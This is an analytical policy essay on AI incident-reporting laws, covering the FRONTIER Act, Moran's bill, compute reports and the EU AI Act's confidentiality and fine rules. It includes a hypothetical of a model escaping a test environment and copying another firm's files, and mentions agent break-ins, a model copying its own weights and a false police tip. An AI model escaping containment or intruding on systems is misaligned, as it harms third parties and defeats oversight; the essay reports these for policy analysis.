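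The protection covers only the report itself and anything created for "the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. A plaintiff could probably demand a root-cause analysis that engineers also used to repair the test system, because it had a second purpose. The protection also applies only to the developer that filed the report, so a prosecutor could use the report against an employee or a cloud provider named in it. Commerce must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about urgent incidents within 48 hours. The bill does not expressly require them to keep the information confidential, so it protects developers less against bad publicity than against lawsuits.

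The FRONTIER Act gives reports weak confidentiality protection. The Under Secretary must let developers report "confidentially" and must restrict access within the department, but the bill's only exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, covers material from the private verification organisations that would assess the largest developers. The word "confidentially" is unlikely to create a second exemption, because a statutory exemption enacted since 2009 must cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA, as Moran's does. Commerce could still withhold trade secrets under FOIA's general exemptions, but it would have to defend each refusal. Once a state attorney general has a copy of a report, that state's public-records law may also apply to it.

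The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The bill would leave in place generally applicable laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include the unfair-competition and nuisance laws under which California sued OpenAI. California would lose its own reporting law but could receive federal reports, including those about incidents in other states, and use them in a similar lawsuit.

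A developer reporting an incident under the FRONTIER Act would also risk having its model suspended. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. An incident report would be an obvious source of evidence for that finding. For a company whose revenue depends on one leading model, a suspension could cost far more than any of the fines.

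### An escaped model under each bill

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a closed environment, and the model gets onto the internet and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers the escape on Monday and reports it to Commerce on Wednesday, explaining that a manager had let engineers switch off a network filter to speed up the test. A state attorney general wants to sue the developer for misleading the public about its precautions. He hopes to use the report, the server logs that recorded the escape as it happened, and an email in which the manager approved switching off the filter. Without the report, he would not have known to look for the email.

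Under the FRONTIER Act, if the state attorney general has opted in, Commerce sends him the report and he may use all of it. He may quote it in his complaint and use it to guide a subpoena for the logs and the email. If the developer is large and its published safety framework promised that the filter would stay on, he can add a claim under the Act, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day. He must notify the US Attorney General of that claim, and it pauses if the federal government sues over the same violation. His claim under the state's consumer law does not depend on the Act.

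Under Moran's bill, he might never see the report. Commerce may share it with "other agencies", including law enforcement, but the bill uses the definition of "agency" from federal administrative law, which means an authority of the federal government. If he got a copy another way, he could not use it as evidence or to bring an enforcement action.

The logs are different because they existed before the report and weren't created for it. If the company whose files the model copied tells him about the escape, he can subpoena the logs and build his case on them. If the developer attached the logs to its report, it might argue that they are "information submitted" to Commerce, which governments may not use against it. That argument should fail, because the bill preserves liability that the state can prove from independently obtained information. Without a clause like this, a developer could prevent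 governments from using its most damaging records against it by attaching them to a report.

The email is the hard case. If the attorney general never saw the report, he will probably never ask for the email, though a broad subpoena might turn it up. If he did see the report and then asks for the email, the developer will object that the request makes derivative use of the report.

Moran's bill also leaves SB 53 in force, so the developer may owe California a separate report about the same escape. The federal restriction would not cover that report because the developer did not submit it under the federal law. A lawyer could also argue that the state report is independently obtained information. California could remove the duplication by accepting the federal rule in place of its own, as SB 53 allows, but it would give up evidence it can now use.

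### Derivative use and the safety exception

Moran's bill preserves liability that "can be established on the basis of information obtained independently of the report". A prosecutor would read this as covering any evidence other than the report, including the email, which came from the developer's mail server. The developer would reply that the prosecutor did not obtain the email independently if the report led him to it. There is some support for this reply elsewhere in the bill, which forbids governments to use submitted information "to bring an enforcement action", since choosing whom to subpoena, and for what, is arguably a step in bringing one.

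A court may well adopt the prosecutor's reading. When California's highest court protected drivers who reported accidents, it expressly excluded evidence derived from their reports, which Moran's bill does not do. In *Shapiro*, the Supreme Court majority read an ambiguous immunity clause about as narrowly as it could. Moran's press release would not help a court much. As reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, it stresses that the government needs information "to act quickly" and mentions sharing with law enforcement, but does not discuss the ban on enforcement use.

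The question matters most for federal agencies, because they can lawfully hold the reports. If Commerce passed a report to the FTC and the FTC subpoenaed the developer a month later, a judge would have to decide whether the report had prompted the subpoena. The bill does not specify who bears the burden of proof, or what the standard is. If the FTC bore it, the agency would need to separate staff who read incident reports from staff who bring cases. If the developer bore it, the protection would often be ineffective, since a developer can't easily find out what an investigator has read.

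The safety exception could weaken the ban further. It lets federal agencies use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The risk need not be serious or imminent, although the bill's clause on near misses refers to a "serious risk". An agency that asked a court to halt unsafe testing would easily fit the exception. An agency seeking a fine could argue that fines also prevent risks by deterring carelessness. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave almost nothing of the ban. But many enforcement cases end in a settlement that combines payments with years of outside audits, and it is unclear whether the exception would cover such a settlement. State officials could not use the exception at all, because they are not "agencies" under the bill.

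The ban is so broad that it needs an exception like this. Read literally, it bars Commerce from using a developer's report to "regulate" that developer, even by ordering it to repair a dangerous fault. The exception has to let the government act on a report without letting it punish the developer for filing it. A clearer text would allow orders to prevent future harm, exclude penalties for past conduct, and state who must prove where derived evidence came from.

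The bill also lets Commerce use a report to enforce the reporting duty. This is reasonable, since otherwise a developer could file a late or false report and then claim protection for the document that proved the violation. But it creates a difficulty for a developer that has already missed the deadline. The report must include the date of discovery, so a developer that comes forward on the fortieth day proves it is 33 days late and faces a penalty of up to $66 million. The Secretary must weigh good faith when setting the amount, but the bill does not guarantee leniency for late reporters.

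Neither bill penalises a developer for being slow to notice an incident, because the reporting deadlines start when the developer knows, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. If the tip had been reportable, most of that delay would have been lawful under either bill. A duty to report incidents can also discourage developers from looking for them, and a heavy daily penalty strengthens that effect.

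### Proposals from researchers and industry

Proposals to protect AI incident reports predate both bills. The earlier proposals combined liability safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, with penalties for deliberate misreporting. Moran's bill offers less protection because it only restricts how reports can be used.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, help to explain why the two bills differ so much. They reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and classified the systems along seven dimensions:

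- the policy goal
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

A reporting system's policy goal shapes much of its design. A system meant for learning depends on people volunteering their mistakes, but accountability requires an authority that can act on those mistakes. Wei and Heim found that few systems attempt both, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two separate systems.

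By that standard, the FRONTIER Act is an accountability system. Moran's bill is harder to classify because its protections suit a learning system, but it sends the reports to the department that decides which developers the law covers, can subpoena their records and can fine them for reporting badly. Wei and Heim observe that reporters tend to have more trust in a collector that has no regulatory powers, and neither bill provides one.

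CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting cybersecurity near misses. However, it would have to publish its investigation findings, which would be useful to anyone preparing a lawsuit.

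Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which sets out the industry's position, asks for legal protections for voluntary sharing. It warns that such sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties or liability. For mandatory reports, it asks instead, chiefly, for precise definitions and deadlines that leave time for analysis. It describes the purpose of these reports as awareness and oversight, and does not ask that regulators be barred from using them.

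Under a 2025 agreement among the Forum's members, a company that receives information from another may use it only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The contract binds the companies that sign it, but it would not by itself protect the information from a government subpoena.

The Forum also thinks that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, but Moran's bill would require developers to report some of them. Wei and Heim call near misses especially valuable because they are much more common than accidents. They report that 82% of the safety incidents in one hospital study caused no harm, and they find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it. The case for a use restriction is therefore strongest for near misses, because there is no victim whose claim it could obstruct.

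Another approach is to change what goes into the report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for public release, technical reproduction and court cases, with standard reports built from broad categories and no narrative text. Such reports give prosecutors less to quote, but engineers also learn less from them. In the example above, the useful fact was that someone had switched off a filter to save time, which a ticked box marked "safeguard failure" would not convey.

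### The case against use restrictions

The most direct objection to a use restriction is that it protects negligent companies. People harmed by an escaped model usually don't know why it escaped, though its developer does. If no plaintiff may obtain the report that best explains the escape, a careless developer may avoid paying for the damage. Wei and Heim draw a related warning from product safety, where manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to hide defects from the public.

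Moran's bill partly addresses this objection, because it protects the report but still lets plaintiffs prove the underlying facts. A plaintiff who knows what to ask for can still seek the logs, the emails and the manager's testimony. But plaintiffs may not know what to ask for, and they could have learned it from a report that named the filter. Better drafting can't remove this disadvantage to victims without also weakening the developer's reason to be frank.

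A second criticism is that fear of enforcement makes companies safer. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. He found that such laws cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because they discouraged unsafe practices. Some companies had avoided reporting stolen data because it was encrypted, even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results suggest developers might take more care if they had to report to officials who could sue them, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

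The evidence bears only indirectly on the choice between the bills. Kesari compared states that require reports to the attorney general with states that don't, but did not compare reports that officials could use with reports that they couldn't. Data breaches also tend to come to light even if the company doesn't report them, because criminals use the stolen data and customers complain. When a model briefly escapes a test environment, there may be nobody outside to complain, so the developer can much more easily keep it secret.

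Critics can also argue that heavy penalties make use restrictions unnecessary. In the earlier example, the firm reported without any use restriction once the penalty for not reporting exceeded $52.5 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day would exceed that after 53 days. But a court may well impose less than the maximum. The developer of the escaped model could also avoid the penalty by reporting that "a network control was not operating", without mentioning the manager.

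It is uncertain whether protecting reports would make companies more candid. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery. But the physicians were predicting their own behavior as individuals, and a company's lawyers may respond differently. Companies may also decline to report even with protection. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, even though NASA, which does not regulate them, collected the reports. However, Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. If so, unrestricted use of reports in enforcement would eventually deprive prosecutors of evidence too.

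The case for protecting a report from use in enforcement depends largely on whether the government would have learned of the incident anyway, as it would have with the Hugging Face attack. If only the developer knows about an escape, protecting the report lets the state learn about the fault in exchange for giving up a case it would probably never have had. A legislature can't know in advance which kind of incident a report will describe, but it could withhold protection when the authorities knew of the incident before the developer reported it. Moran's clause on independent information comes close to doing this, and would do it more reliably if it explicitly addressed derivative use, meaning the use of evidence that officials find by following up a report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that governments support independent incident databases to check what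 companies report, which would also give officials more incidents they could investigate without relying on a company's own report.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has advanced far. GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that Moran introduced his as H.R. 9477 on 25 June, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* reports that two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined as cosponsors in August, and that the House had held no recorded vote on it by then.

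The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has broader sponsorship. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). He added that the House might combine the bill with 11 other AI bills for a floor vote in December. Members could use a combined bill to add Moran's restrictions to Obernolte's reporting duty, but they would have to reconcile those restrictions with the states' right to receive reports and sue. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

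The executive branch has started to collect reports without either bill. Hoefer writes that in October a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices that ask developers to preserve evidence, analyse root causes and share incidents and near misses with the government. Voluntary guidance cannot by itself stop plaintiffs, regulators or prosecutors from using what developers share.

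## Compute reports in the United States and the European Union

The first AI reports the US government required were about computing power, not incidents. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union currently requires compute reports.

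Governments collect compute reports largely to find out which developers their rules cover, so a legislature can't sensibly forbid officials to punish a developer based on those reports, as it can with incident reports while still learning from them. The law can still keep compute figures secret, or stop officials from using them to enforce unrelated laws.

### The American reports, 2023–2025

The Commerce Department assigned collection of the reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September, the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau each quarter of training runs above 10^26 operations and of computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, including any planned for the next six months. A cluster just over that threshold,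 running at its theoretical peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

After each notice the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The bureau could also ask about anything else. A company that filed once would have to file for at least seven more quarters, even if it had nothing new to report. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, an average of at least 333 hours each.

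Legally, this was a survey of the defence industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, and how reliable and secure the models were, before the armed forces came to depend on them. But the bureau also said in its public announcement that the reports would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", a purpose so broad that it rules out very few later uses.

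Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The bureau had also asked for advice on confidentiality, but only on how to collect and store data it called "extremely sensitive", not on which uses of the data to rule out.

### What section 705(d) protects

The bureau promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That clause bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential, or that the person supplying it asks to keep confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

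Congress wrote the clause two years after *Shapiro*, in language very close to the wartime price-control law that had failed to protect the fruit wholesaler. Like that law, the clause restricts disclosure but not use, so the bureau itself could act on a report without disclosing it. The clause might make it awkward for the government to file a report in open court, but would not prevent derivative use.

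Earlier versions of section 705 gave somewhat more protection to people who supplied information. Until 1970, individuals who claimed their privilege against self-incrimination and then had to testify or produce documents received immunity from prosecution. Companies never had that immunity. In 1953 Congress also barred disclosure of the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, the Korean War price-control agency, "either to the public or to another Federal agency", except that the Justice Department could use them as it thought necessary. Congress deleted this rule in 1992.

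The deleted rule makes it harder to tell whether the bureau could have passed compute reports to another agency, such as the FTC. A company could argue that "disclosed" has always included disclosure to other agencies, since Congress used the word that way in 1953. The government could reply that Congress named other agencies when it meant to include them, and that the surviving clause does not name them.

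The Act contains a weak form of purpose limitation. Before officials use the power to collect information, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. But this limits only what officials may collect, and nothing in section 705 forbids them from later using the information for another purpose.

For AI companies, the most likely second purpose was export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security also decides who may ship advanced chips abroad and investigates violations, and its Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signed the reporting proposal, which covered the foreign branches of American companies. If such a company reported a cluster at its branch in Malaysia, giving the location and total computing power as the executive order required, the bureau could estimate how many chips the cluster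 contained and compare the result with the export licences it had granted. If the numbers didn't match, its investigators could subpoena the shipping records. The bureau could do all this without disclosing the report to anyone outside it.

A company with that worry risked little by not reporting. The maximum fine for willfully failing to report was $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. Individual executives had a stronger reason to comply because they could face up to a year in prison.

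The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy. It never took effect because it depended on the revoked order. The government kept the power to try again, since section 705 lets the President demand reports while the Act is in force and for two years afterwards. Section 705 also sets no date for destroying information already collected, so the answers to the 2024 survey passed to an administration with different aims.

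No comparable federal duty appears to have replaced the order by December 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define the models they cover, but each developer initially does its own counting.

### The European threshold

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends roughly this use of compute, as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. It argues that tests of the model itself should then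 determine what safeguards it needs.

Passing the filter nonetheless brings extra duties. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine developers that don't. The developer's notice goes to the Commission too. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, but the developer has still conceded in writing that the extra duties apply to it. It could hardly refuse to send the notice by citing the *Orkem* judgment, because a compute total is a fact and not an admission of wrongdoing.

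A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to choose a low estimate of its compute, and may be able to do so without lying. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (the model's weights) per token (a fragment of text) of training data. A hypothetical model has 120 billion parameters and is trained on 13 trillion tokens. A larger model with 300 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the company also used the same synthetic text to train three other models.

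| What the developer counts | Total operations | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| The training run alone | 9.36 × 10^24 | No |
| The run and a quarter of the work of writing the synthetic text | 9.66 × 10^24 | No |
| The run and all of that work | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

An explanatory recital to the AI Act counts synthetic data towards the total, which rules out the first row but does not settle how to divide the work among four models. The American proposal of 2024 defined training more narrowly, as a process by which a model "learns from data", which would arguably have excluded the generation of that data by another model. The proposal was more precise about arithmetic, specifying that one multiplication combined with one addition counts as two operations; counting the pair as one would have halved a developer's total.

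These choices have become more important as training methods have changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, the first stage, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. Developers now put much more effort into synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's output) and reasoning training after pre-training. Epoch AI finds that regulatory frameworks often don't count this work.

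The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the Commission can request. It must include the computing resources used, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission could use the energy figure to check the reported computing resources. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 10^25 operations take just under 10 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 operations and 20 gigawatt-hours would need to explain why it used more than twice the expected energy. But a developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources, in which case the two figures will agree even if the operation count is wrong.

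The number of reports to check will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

### How little outsiders know

Outside estimates of training compute can be poor. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind the company's models, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time.

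The next day, an outsider, Vladimir Nesov, revised his estimate of the compute used in the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series. He was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that called the news bad for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov had put the figure at about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working out what size of model would fit the company's prices and costs. That guess implied about 650 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and 120 tokens of training text per active parameter. His new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the rule of thumb above, the total falls from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 operations, so one statement by the company moved an informed estimate from well above California's threshold to below it.

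A regulator with only public estimates could not tell if a developer had underreported its compute by 10% or 20%. Even Anthropic's statement doesn't settle much, because "most" doesn't specify which models were above the threshold. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have been above it.

There is some reason to believe Anthropic. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information would put the company at some disadvantage against its competitors. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose that. But such a company could publish the same sentence, and outsiders could not tell its motive from Anthropic's.

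McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, whichever kind of critical incident it resembled. But he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he may have inferred OpenAI's.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss, another number that developers could report. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based on it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that a loss limit would be easy to game, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains. A developer could adjust the end of pretraining to make the loss look worse, at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a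 model for its loss. To score worse on a broad test of ability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

Developers can manipulate compute figures in the same way, since customers don't care how a developer counts its operations. Compute may also be getting less useful as a warning. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, because better algorithms now contribute more than larger runs.

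Independent inspection would reduce reliance on the developer's word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how the company divides its computing power among different kinds of work, and to let outside evaluators monitor such figures with access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could settle the question of the synthetic text in the invented example by reading the logs, but so far they would do so under a voluntary commitment rather than a statute.

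### Reports by cloud providers about their customers

A government can also request reports from the company that rents out the chips. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office. Section 705(d) would not have covered these reports, because the proposal relied on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

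That clause would have done little for the customers, because under section 705(d) only the person who supplies information can ask for confidential treatment, and here that person is the cloud provider. The use restriction in Moran's bill also protects only the company that files. To protect customers, a legislature would have to give them their own rights, such as notice of the report and a chance to correct it.

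The government might reasonably decide not to promise cloud providers anything about how it will use their reports on customers. Unlike the developer in the reporting model, a cloud provider faces no sanction for what it reports about a customer. It risks only the cost of the paperwork and some lost business, so a moderate penalty for failing to report should be enough to make it report without such a promise. And the main reason to collect these reports is to identify customers for investigation.

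The customer could also split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into three successive stages at three providers, none of which would handle more than 4 × 10^25. Bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reports in the same way, and US law makes that a crime. The customer could instead buy its own chips or rent from a provider outside American jurisdiction. Any of these responses would leave the government knowing less than before, though each would delay the customer or cost it money.

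Cloud records are also an inexact check on developers' reports. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, the provider can calculate that the customer performed at most 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak, which is not unusual, the true figure is 3.6 × 10^25. The provider also may not know whether the customer was training a model or running one. Both companies could therefore report honestly, with the provider's figure above the American threshold and the developer's below it.

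To do better, the provider would have to look more closely at its customer's work, and the two may be competitors. Google and Amazon both rent computing power to Anthropic and build models of their own. A rule that required them to inspect training runs would need to restrict their own use of the information, because limits on government use would not apply to them.

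## Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act, and a German rule on breach notices

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the European Union and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act keeps these reports confidential but lets the authorities that receive them use them to investigate and fine the reporting company. Germany has a different rule for a similar document, the notice an organisation must send its data protection regulator after a data breach. Since 2009, German law has barred officials from using such a notice to punish the sender unless the sender consents.

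### Who has to report, and from when

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually those above the EU's compute threshold, to report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

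An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Reporting the last kind is awkward for the company because it comes close to admitting that somebody broke the law. If a hiring system rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, its provider could hardly report this without describing unlawful discrimination, though the employer might share the blame.

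Article 73 sets reporting deadlines in days. Article 55 requires only that developers report "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it.

| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere | No separate deadline | 5 days |
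| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

A provider may start with an incomplete report, but Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* points out that it cannot wait weeks for an internal investigation to finish. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This preserves evidence that can be used to impose a fine as well as to repair the system.

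The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because they include the definition of a high-risk system. Even then, the new duties will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly.

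The delay gives the Commission more time to finish its guidance on Article 73. It published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The announcement, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the reports. The Commission therefore wants the same reports to serve both learning and enforcement, which Wei and Heim found few reporting systems attempt.

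### Offices that both collect reports and impose fines

Under both duties, the body that receives the reports also enforces the rules. A market surveillance authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures, such as ordering a product off the market, within seven days. It must also tell the Commission. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that enforce those rights, which may have their own penalties.

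The AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The omnibus extended the AI Office's role to many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a system is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to a national authority. The same office may enter the provider's premises, copy its records, question its staff and impose fines.

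The 3% ceiling for a general-purpose model applies both to a failure to report and to the failure that caused the incident. If the Commission imposed the maximum for each, the earlier model's penalty for not reporting, *F*, would equal the original sanction, *S*. Ignoring the cost of paperwork, the company would do better to report whenever *p* was less than twice *q*. At the earlier values of 40% for *p* and 20% for *q*, it would be almost indifferent, whereas with a $1 million penalty for not reporting it clearly preferred to stay silent. In practice, the Commission may fine well below the ceiling or treat the two failures as one.

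### What Article 78 protects

Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule, covers reports under both duties. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must also protect security interests, inspections, investigations, and criminal or administrative proceedings. Some of this secrecy helps enforcement by keeping companies from learning too early what investigators know.

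The article contains weak elements of purpose limitation. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers, and must delete data they no longer need for the original purpose. But those powers include imposing fines, so an authority would have a reason to keep a report while a penalty case is open.

Article 78 also does little to restrict exchanges between authorities. It preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and any duty to supply information under national criminal law. It does not list permitted purposes for exchanges within the EU. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article does not stop an authority from citing a report in a decision to fine the company that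 filed it, or from using it as a lead.

The omnibus added a sentence in Article 75a(8) providing that information collected under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". Those purposes include enforcing the AI Act. The restriction may not cover incident reports at all, because the duty to report incidents to the AI Office is in Article 75, while Article 75a deals with information that the Office obtains through its investigative powers.

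The omnibus's explanatory recitals contain a stronger limit. Where an AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. The same applies in reverse. This would restrict how officials use the information, but only between these two laws, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU regulation without creating binding rules.

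The company also risks having to disclose an incident report to private claimants. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU product liability directive, which covers software, requires that national courts have the power to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant with a plausible case. Courts must protect trade secrets, but Article 78 of the AI Act binds the people who apply the Act and gives the company no general right to withhold its own copy of the report from a claimant.

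### Credit for companies that report

The Act gives some credit for reporting, but only in certain cases. Under Article 99, an authority that fines the provider of an AI system must consider how it learned of the infringement, in particular whether the provider reported it. The omnibus applies the same factors when the AI Office fines a provider of an AI system under its supervision.

Article 101, on fines for general-purpose models, requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality and any commitments the developer has made, including those in a code of practice. The article does not mention self-reporting, so the Commission is not specifically required to consider it, though OpenAI could argue that reporting under the Code deserves leniency and the Commission could agree. The same AI Office could therefore have to consider a self-report about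 a hiring chatbot but not one about the model it runs on.

Even the credit in Article 99 may do little to reduce a fine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains almost the same factor, and in 2017 the EU's data protection regulators agreed that a company should get no reduction merely for fulfilling its duty to notify a breach. If AI authorities take the same view, a mandatory incident report will not lower the fine, though full cooperation afterwards might. Neither article provides a safe harbour.

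### How Brussels has used reports so far

Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed the Commission on their agents' summer break-ins before announcing them. That was just before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. On 29 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, which covered the security and monitoring of models among other topics.

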